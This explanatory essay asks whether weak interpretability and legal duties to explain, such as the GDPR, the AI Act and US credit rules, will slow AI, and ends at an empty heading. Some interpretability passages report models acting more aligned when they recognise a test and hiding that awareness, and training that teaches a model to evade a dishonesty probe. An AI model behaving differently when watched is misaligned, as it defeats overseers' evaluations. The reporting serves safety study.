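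Superposition occurs when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it happens in very small networks and suspected that it happens in large ones too. Larger networks do contain mixed neurons, which respond to unrelated concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes one in an image model that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. But mixed neurons don't prove superposition, because researchers would have to find more concepts than neurons, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out. Superposition may also be less of a problem for the most important concepts. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it suits rare concepts, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner representations.

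### Scores for each input

Feature attribution methods score each input by how much it contributed to the output, without examining the network's interior. The inputs might be a loan applicant's income and credit history, or the pixels of an X-ray. The scores are easy to show to users, and researchers have used them in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis.

A score can show that an input mattered without showing what the model did with it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes an image classifier given a photograph of a dog. Almost the same pixels were highlighted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute".

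Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more serious limit. It applies to two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and to any other method with the same two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores of all the inputs add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over a set of comparison cases, the baseline.
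- **Linearity.** If the model just adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the score it would get if its contribution were the whole model.

Both properties sound desirable, but problems arise when someone wants to know what would happen if an input changed, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant.

Suppose a lender's model has several inputs but uses only income. Under linearity and completeness, the other inputs score zero, so income's score is the entire difference between an applicant's chance of approval and the baseline average. If the model gives an applicant earning $50,000 a 60 percent chance of approval and the baseline average is 40 percent, income scores +0.2.

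In one such model, A, the chance of approval rises with income between $45,000 and $55,000, while in another, B, it falls. Both give 60 percent at the applicant's income of $50,000. A designer can change either model's output for incomes outside that range until the average is 40 percent. Income then scores +0.2 in both models, although a small raise would help the applicant in A and hurt them in B.

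Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same construction works for any score and any pair of behaviors near the applicant, if some baseline cases lie outside the range and the model is flexible enough to take the required shape. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

The last step shows how little the score is worth as evidence. Anyone who sees only the score has to treat A and B alike. Suppose they answer "falls" with probability h. They are then right about B with probability h and right about A with probability 1 − h, so their two success rates add up to 1. A coin toss does equally well. In the theorem's terms,

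specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity and sensitivity are the success rates in the worst case for each of the two behaviors.

A worst-case proof doesn't show whether networks trained on real data behave like A and B, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only small changes to a case sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

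Some methods still work despite the theorems. Standard attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, is reliable for changes that small. And a user can always alter the input and run the model again. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5 percent can move the output by 1 percent. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials would detect this with 92 percent probability and no false alarms. With ten inputs, similar accuracy takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Repeated trials are therefore practical for a loan model but not for every combination of words in a long document.

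*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate limit that affects even very simple functions when their inputs are correlated, and shows that scoring groups of inputs together can avoid it. These results rule out certain kinds of summary, which is a reason to distrust many existing explanations, but they don't show that explanation is impossible.

### Concepts inside the network

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, and their simplest tool is the linear probe. They record the activations while the model processes texts about cats, average them, and treat the result as the "cat direction". If later activations point in roughly the same direction, the model is probably processing something about cats.

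Probes take little compute and are still widely used, but they find only concepts that someone thought to look for. They also work badly as a training tool. If developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects dishonesty, training may just change how the model represents dishonesty so that the probe misses it.

Around 2023 researchers began using sparse autoencoders to look for all of a model's concepts at once. These break activations down into combinations of neurons that ideally each stand for one concept. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million such "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, though even a small model may contain a billion. Researchers could also trace some short chains of reasoning. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for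 Texas, which then helped to activate one for Austin.

Maps of the features inside AI models were less reliable than they looked. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams got different results from the same model. A feature that researchers labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

A model's written reasoning is much easier to read than its activations and often helps people follow its approach to a problem. But it is an incomplete guide to how the model reached its answer, because the text can leave out some of the computation.

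### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for people to read directly, rather than opaque models that have to be explained. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, people could use the explanation and wouldn't need the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which.

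An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly while relying on different information from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation can use race as a substitute for them.

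Rudin also thinks courts could do without COMPAS. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if staff mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. But a company can charge for each COMPAS prediction, and she sees no clear way to make money from three rules that anyone can read.

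Many researchers disagree with Rudin because they expect simpler models to be less accurate. Rudin acknowledges that reviews of the field generally assumed this trade-off. DARPA, the American defense research agency, illustrated it with a chart in a funding announcement, but she points out that the chart contained no data. She argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it found mistakes in the data and its own assumptions, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

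Rudin's evidence is persuasive for decisions like bail, where a few facts contain most of the useful information. It has little bearing on systems that write software or prove theorems, because nobody has a three-rule model that can do either. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, although she thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. If she is right, simple models should take over some sensitive decisions. That would limit the deployment of complex AI but have little effect on its progress.

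### Amodei's race

The leading developers can't switch to simple models, so they need ways to understand complex ones. Amodei argued in April 2025 that this need had become urgent. Developers set the conditions in which a model develops but don't design its mechanisms, so they can't reliably find every trick that gets around its safeguards or predict whether it will deceive people. They also can't put firm limits on its mistakes, which keeps AI out of some high-stakes work.

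Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find a wide range of faults even in very advanced models, and he bet that researchers would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He feared that even this might come too late, because AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He called for more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. He argued that the export controls would give democracies a lead, part of which they could use to give interpretability time to catch up.

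None of this implies that AI will slow down. Amodei considers progress in the technology unstoppable and worries that understanding of it will fall too far behind.

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were pessimistic about explanation. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 912 of them estimated the chance that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. "True reasons" meant that the system correctly explained its internal decision-making in a way people could understand. Only 20 percent of respondents gave this better than even odds, and the median answer was "unlikely", or 10 to 40 percent. A separate, easier question asked whether people in 2043 could trust at least some leading systems to explain their actions accurately, and the median answer was an even chance.

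### Lower aims and better tools

Some of the best-known interpretability teams have since lowered their aims. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but by the time of his July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he was hoping for partial understanding. The interview's summary suggests that identifying 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would be useful if other safety techniques filled the gaps.

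In December 2025 his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would concentrate on specific safety problems, because near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and regretted judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations. Practical tests were more informative, and the results were often disappointing. For example, the team had expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

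One critic replied that great discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers who consider only plans likely to work within ten years will miss them. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Nanda's team didn't rule out the ambitious approach succeeding with more time.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, but now favors research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why Claude misbehaved in a particular case (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This fits Amodei's goal for 2027 fairly well, since detecting most problems doesn't require a complete account of the model.

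The tools have since improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates activations into ordinary language. One copy of a model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training improves both until the rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals, which is possible only if the descriptions contain much of the information in the activations.

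Anthropic used the method to find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from weak clues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

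The descriptions can also contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might include a king the text never mentions, though the general theme is usually right. The researchers therefore confirm important findings in other ways. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a model's plan for a rhyme and used the edited description to alter the activation. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

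Other work in 2026 suggested that models may be more readable than researchers had thought. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that a single neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They selected neurons without further training and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, has also argued that networks are more legible than people assume. His controversial work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during talks about acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

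Investigators get good leads from these tools but cannot yet rely on them to find most problems. Nobody knows what share of problems the tools miss, partly because there is often no independent record of what a model has represented internally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, could not directly check whether a model "believed" it was being tested. They could only make the tests more or less realistic and see whether the readings changed as expected.

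### What poor explanation would hold back

Anthropic's capability scores rose faster after February 2025 than before, during the same period that DeepMind's team gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering of models. This is strong evidence against the broad claim that developers must understand a model to improve it. Training requires a way to score outputs, and a score can be accurate even if nobody knows how the model produced the output. Poor explanation could still hold back some parts of AI development.

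Finding faults is one of them. In the Russian case, the cause was hard to guess from the symptom. Without the descriptions, the developers might have had to search through the training data or retrain the model without knowing whether that would help. But one case doesn't show how much time better explanations would save overall. Poor understanding can also make a repair look more successful than it is. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for removing hazardous knowledge from models and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

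Reliability depends less on explanation when people can check the results. Tests can check a program, and a proof checker can verify a proof, without any information about how a model produced it. Testing works less well for rare failures. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 cases, a developer who tests 10,000 cases has a 90 percent chance of seeing none. The firm limits on error that Amodei hopes for would be most valuable for these rare failures.

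Poor explanation is a bigger obstacle to letting systems act alone, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, misaligned behavior appeared about 8 percent of the time, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that readings for Opus 4.6 showed signs of test awareness more than 5 percent of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4 percent in ordinary use. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the test in writing.

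Doubts about whether AI systems can be explained well enough mainly affect deployment, but they can also slow AI progress because laboratories use their own models for research. If a laboratory can't trust a model to do research unsupervised, people have to review the model's experiments, and the time they have for this limits how fast the research can go.

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks, which shows that such concerns can slow development somewhat. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. Poor understanding was only part of the reason, because the company also wanted better protection against theft. Before adopting a major algorithmic advance, Anthropic now checks whether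 it could still monitor its models. If it rejected a large efficiency gain because it could not, poor explanation would slow progress directly.

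## Does lack of explanation keep AI out of use?

People who expect a slowdown claim that hospitals, banks, courts and government agencies won't use AI systems they can't explain, or won't be allowed to. There are three possible obstacles. The law may entitle someone to the reasons for a decision, a professional who relied on an AI system may have to justify doing so if something goes wrong, and users may not trust a system whose reasons they can't see. One obstacle can be present without the others. For example, a bank can satisfy the law with an explanation that doesn't convince its customers, and a doctor may trust a tool that would be hard to defend in court.

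### The European right to an explanation

The European Union has some of the strongest legal duties to explain automated decisions. Its data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, and it entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to have an individual decision explained. In February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does.

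An Austrian phone company had refused the contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her, including her score, suggested very good credit, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford the €10. According to the CJEU judgment, an expert appointed by a Viennese court wanted the firm to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value.

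*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its ruling, says that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Giving them an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell them how far the result would have changed if their data had been different. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

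If a black-box model has few inputs, a lender can provide much of this by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the model. That isn't practical for a language model that reads years of bank transactions.

Knowing what would have changed a result is not quite the same as knowing the principles behind it. The ruling leaves open to argument how much a company must find out about a model it doesn't understand itself. Dun & Bradstreet defended itself by claiming secrecy, and the expert assumed there was a formula to disclose.

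### Article 86 and its timetable

The GDPR right applies to fully automated decisions, although the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the "high-risk" uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring and credit scoring. The article entitles people to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where no other EU law provides this right.

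The annex doesn't cover ordinary medical diagnosis, which mostly falls under product-safety rules, so patients generally can't use Article 86 to find out why software flagged a scan.

On a lenient reading, an organization could comply without knowing anything about how the model works internally. A bank might explain that the system scored an application 38 out of 100, that applications scoring below 50 go to a loan officer, and that the officer refused the loan because of the applicant's debts. But if the officer just follows the system's recommendations, the applicant learns very little from this explanation.

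BEUC, the European consumer organization, warns in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the right could become a formality. It wants explanations to contain enough information for people to recognize a breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC argues that the CJEU's interpretation of the GDPR should also apply to Article 86, but the ruling concerned only the GDPR.

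It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An amending law passed that summer does not list Article 86 among the provisions it delays (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But it delays until December 2, 2027 the rules for classifying the uses in the annex as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification.

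The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that installs a credit model in early 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still require one.

The GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed amending the regulation's article on automated decisions, but the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change in an early draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the Council approved its negotiating text on October 21, 2026, and that the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position. The existing rules apply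 until the Council and Parliament agree.

### Credit and sentencing in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of AI decisions, but since the 1970s lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants to the specific principal reasons, so a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

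The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to find the reasons a scoring system rejected an applicant. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 5 | 25 | 20 |
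| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Payment history | 40 | 42 | 2 |

The lender would give income and time in current job as the main reasons, but it wouldn't have to explain how they counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, for example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

This method works because a traditional scorecard adds up separate points for each factor. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on everything else in the application, so there are no separate points to compare. The lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, for example with SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that an applicant can't reliably infer from such an estimate whether a higher income would help, but American lenders don't have to include that information in the notice. A lender using a black-box model can therefore meet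 the American duty more easily than the European one, though the applicant may learn less from the notice.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit, even when they use a complex model. Lenders that can't identify those reasons therefore can't lawfully use the model for credit decisions. They would probably lose little accuracy by using a simpler model, if Rudin is right that simple models usually perform about as well on structured data.

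American courts have been more tolerant of unexplained scores. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a COMPAS risk score, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose calculation was secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, but it required warnings about the limits of such scores and said the scores must not be the deciding factor. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* cites the case as an example of weak accountability. The case is also evidence against the claim that courts won't use tools they can't explain.

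### Defending a decision afterwards

To avoid professional liability, a doctor or banker may have to show that relying on an AI system was reasonable. This doesn't necessarily require explaining how the system works.

The Spanish trade association AEPROSER, in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, similarly distinguishes between explaining a model and being able to reconstruct a bank's decision. To reconstruct a decision, the bank needs records of the data, the model, its output, the human checks and the person responsible. It can keep all of these even for a model that nobody understands. The records would show who approved a loan and on what basis, but not why the model gave the applicant a particular score.

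In medicine, liability may depend more on whether the treatment is standard than on how well an AI system explains its advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose patient had been harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favorably for accepting the advice. When it recommended unusual care, they did not judge doctors more favorably for rejecting it.

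These cases were hypothetical, and real juries hear from expert witnesses. But the results suggest that AI can reduce a doctor's legal risk when it supports normal practice, even if nobody can explain its reasoning in detail. A doctor who follows unusual advice has a weaker defense and would benefit more from a good explanation.

### What people say they want

McKinsey's *Building AI trust* reports that 40 percent of respondents to its 2024 survey identified explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. This shows that explainability is a common concern, but not how many projects it stopped. People often misreport the result as 40 percent of companies being prevented from adopting AI. Only 17 percent of respondents said they were working to reduce the risk, so at least 23 percent saw it but were not doing so. McKinsey also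 says that the number of companies adopting AI surged during 2024.

Brookings describes a 2020 study of 20 organizations, based on about 30 interviews. Most of the explanation tools in the study served the organizations' own engineers, who used them to check whether a model was relying on misleading patterns. Organizations found it hard to give explanations to customers, partly because of privacy risks and partly because they weren't sure what the explanations were meant to achieve. The study is small and predates today's language models, but it shows that organizations could use AI without explaining it to the people affected.

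The public values explanations too, but usually less than accuracy. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 participants. People wanted AI to be interpretable across many uses, especially when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they favored accuracy, and did so more strongly under those same conditions.

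Researchers who ask only whether explanation matters will therefore overstate how much its absence deters people. However, these participants judged descriptions of systems, and someone who has just been refused a transplant may feel differently.

In experiments with money at stake, people also skipped explanations they could have had. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes work by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real $10,000 loan to one of two unemployed borrowers. About 80 percent chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation of them.

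Some participants seemed to avoid uncomfortable information. Those who earned more if the loan was repaid were more likely to skip explanations that might involve race or gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip them than participants with neutral pay. The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details.

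Chan's second experiment removed the fairness question and tested whether people could recognize a useful explanation. An AI had labeled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate, which is no reason to expect a default.

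The amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent, although it should have become more valuable to them, because they now knew they could disregard the label if the gap was the reason for it. The amount rose, by 23.7 percent, only when Chan guided them through the logic.

Low demand for explanations is therefore poor evidence that they are useless. It does suggest that many decision-makers will use AI without them, especially if its predictions help them earn more. The people affected by the decisions have different interests and usually don't choose the system.

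An explanation can also increase opposition. In 2020, students in England learned that an algorithm had set their exam grades partly from their schools' past results, which favored students at rich schools. Brookings points out that the algorithm was simple. People understood it well enough to see why it was unfair, and they protested.

### Medicine and unexplained treatments

Medicine is a good test of the claim because mistakes can be fatal and doctors are used to giving reasons. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that demanding explanations from AI would be inconsistent when medicine often does without them. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

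London also thinks explanations can give false confidence, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats can lead to sudden death, so the treatment seemed reasonable, but a trial found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die. London would rather see systems carefully tested for accuracy at particular tasks and used only for the tasks they pass.

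The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug is the same substance in every hospital, whereas an AI system may work less well with a different scanner or different patients. Its developer can also replace it with a new version that no trial has tested.

A more serious objection comes from a pneumonia project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015). Researchers trained models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma patients had survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively, frequently in intensive care, and sending them home would have removed the treatment that kept them alive.

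The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same rule, along with others that nobody had noticed. Testing its predictions on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since asthma was associated with lower mortality in those records. A trial in which the system influenced treatment might have revealed it, but would have put patients at risk. The researchers found the rule without that risk by reading the simpler model.

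This is a strong argument for models that people can read directly, but a weaker one for adding explanations to opaque models. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that present methods can't reliably justify a decision about an individual patient. For instance, a heat map may highlight part of a lung on an X-ray without showing whether the model detected fluid there or an irrelevant feature of the image. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues still consider these methods useful for finding faults during development, but they would rely on thorough validation to protect patients.

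### The Swedish mammography trial

One example of such validation is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening supported by AI. The AI marked suspicious areas on each X-ray and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *The Lancet*. They counted cancers diagnosed between screenings to measure how many each method had missed. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

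Based on this evidence, a health service can decide to use the system without knowing how the network recognizes a tumor. The trial measured what happened to patients when radiologists worked with AI, so its results include the effects of any mistakes that came from trusting the system too much or too little. The trial doesn't show that AI could replace the radiologists, who still read every X-ray and could examine the marked areas themselves.

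The trial also shows the main drawback of this approach, which is the time it takes. Recruitment began in 2021, and the full results appeared in January 2026. Leading AI developers release several new models a year, so a hospital that required a trial like this for every version would always be using old technology. Smaller tests can cover minor updates, but somebody has to decide which updates are minor. Testing outcomes instead of requiring explanations can therefore make a system acceptable but still delay its deployment by years.

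### Where proof and testing can replace explanation

Software can sometimes avoid this wait, because a proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, though it sometimes had to fix bugs it had found first. This kind of work used to be too expensive for most software. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

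A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Users can therefore rely on a checked proof written by Claude without trusting Claude, as long as they trust that the checker works and that the statement it checked is the one they meant to prove.

But a proof covers only the property that someone has written down. One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the software does what its users want. People still have to choose the right property, and a valid proof of the wrong one can be useless.

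Many decisions can't be checked this way. Nobody can write a formal definition that would let a computer verify from a scan that a patient has cancer, or from a form that an applicant will repay a loan. Organizations have to rely on outcomes instead, and outcomes are a good substitute for explanation only when people can observe enough of them reasonably soon. Breast screening meets those conditions fairly well, since most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms.

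A model's average accuracy also doesn't resolve an individual's complaint. Suppose a credit model is right about 95 percent of applicants, and a customer is among the other 5 percent because their file contains someone else's debts. The customer can't find the error from the model's overall accuracy. They need to know which data the lender used, as the CJEU recognized. Testing can't replace that explanation, but the lender can often provide it without understanding the whole model.

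A further problem in lending is that the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 680 repay, the model looks excellent, but the lender can't tell whether the model wrongly rejected 10 or 200 of the other 300. The lender could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses. Courts have the same problem with defendants they keep in jail before trial, but they could hardly release some of them at random to test a risk score.

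## The case that public hostility will slow AI, and what past resistance achieved

People can oppose an AI system that is accurate, well tested and lawful because they think nobody should build or use it. In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that such opposition could slow AI progress. He made the argument in his entry to a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which asked how likely it was that by 2043 someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work.

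Miller's answer starts with how hard AGI is to build and how much talent, money, hardware and other resources developers can put into it. He thinks most forecasters concentrate on the difficulty and assume that the resources will keep growing. A moral backlash could cut off those resources, and he considers such a backlash fairly likely by 2043.

### From outrage to stigma

People have already learned to fear AI from novels and films such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, so Miller thinks events that connect this fear to real life would be enough to start a backlash. He expects job losses to be one trigger. Language models may replace lawyers, accountants and programmers before robots replace manual workers. These professionals are educated and politically active, and once unemployed they would have plenty of time to organize. Sexual uses, such as erotic chatbots that imitate a neighbor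 or deepfake pornography of celebrities, could offend both religious conservatives and feminists. Terrorists or stalkers could also use AI to kill, for example by hacking self-driving cars.

Anger about particular harms would then turn into moral stigma, the belief that an activity is evil and taints everyone connected with it. Miller argues that stigma would reduce AI developers' resources at four chokepoints.

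He describes the effect on talent most vividly. AI researchers are used to high status and have little experience of being hated, and they could easily find well-paid work in gaming or cybersecurity. He expects that most would leave the field if their families disowned them and landlords refused to rent to them.

Funding would shrink too, because investors who already avoid tobacco and gambling could also avoid AI. A large company that owned an AI laboratory would share the laboratory's bad reputation. As some investors sold their shares, others would sell because they expected the price to fall further, until the company closed or sold the laboratory. Suppliers, from chipmakers and cloud companies to banks and caterers, would drop AI customers to protect their own reputations.

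Law is the last point at which public hostility can block a technology. Governments banned chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s fairly easily because the public already abhorred them.

Miller expects regulation alone to do little to delay AI, since people who want to build AGI will look for ways around the rules. Stigma would make evasion harder. If most people thought AGI research was evil, friends and colleagues would report it, and governments wouldn't have to monitor every computer. Prosecutors could also use existing laws against reckless endangerment before lawmakers passed new ones. Miller thinks global regulation of AI is probably impossible without stigma.

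His essay takes no position on whether a backlash would be good. But he told a reader that he would probably go on to argue that one could be a good way to reduce the risk of human extinction, so he is not a neutral forecaster.

### Objections to the argument

One reader objected that the potential gains from AI are so large that companies will keep improving it whatever people think of them. Most activities that societies have suppressed enrich only a few people. Human cloning is a closer comparison, but its benefits are uncertain and it needs specialized equipment, whereas the whole economy uses computers.

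Miller replied that the benefits of AGI are speculative, and that people who think AI is evil won't believe in them anyway. He added that behavior genetics and intelligence research also promised large benefits before political attacks crushed both fields. Behavior genetics is a poor example because the field is still active, and its researchers have since searched the DNA of three million people for links to educational attainment. The field also never offered companies anything like the revenue that AI does.

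Another reader expected at least one country to consider AGI necessary for national security. Miller answered that the United States was the only significant developer, so American companies could end the race by stopping. That answer is much weaker now that the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

A more sympathetic reader agreed that a backlash was coming but doubted that it would slow AI much. This reader thought the outrage would probably concern misuse of existing systems, and that the resulting measures would be badly aimed and poorly coordinated between countries. Miller admitted he was very unsure about this. He argued that a backlash would need only a few million committed and influential activists, not billions, because they would far outnumber the AI industry.

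Some readers also worried that AI would become a partisan issue, and Miller found it hard to imagine that it wouldn't. This is a serious problem for his theory, because if only half a country considers AI research shameful, researchers can still find friends, employers and landlords in the other half.

### What can be checked in 2026

Most of Miller's forecast can't be tested yet, because he expected job losses to provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years, which means 2028 at the earliest. But the chokepoints he identified should restrict AI more as hostility grows, and polls and local votes on data centers suggest that hostility has grown.

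Despite public hostility, cloud companies are spending far more on AI, and memory makers are signing long contracts to supply it. There is also no sign that researchers are leaving AI in large numbers. Law has changed more than funding, supplies or staffing, since legislators and town councils have begun to impose restrictions.

This counts against a gradual version of the theory, in which developers lose some money and staff each time hostility rises. It doesn't rule out a sudden change, because disliking AI is still far short of treating its researchers as outcasts. Miller polled his Twitter followers in September 2022, and the 731 votes showed slightly positive attitudes towards AI researchers. The sample was small, unrepresentative and taken before ChatGPT came out, but it suggests that opinion had a long way to move.

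The response to sexual uses of AI has so far been closer to what his critics expected. In 2025 the US Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The law does not restrict AI research.

### Nuclear power in the United States

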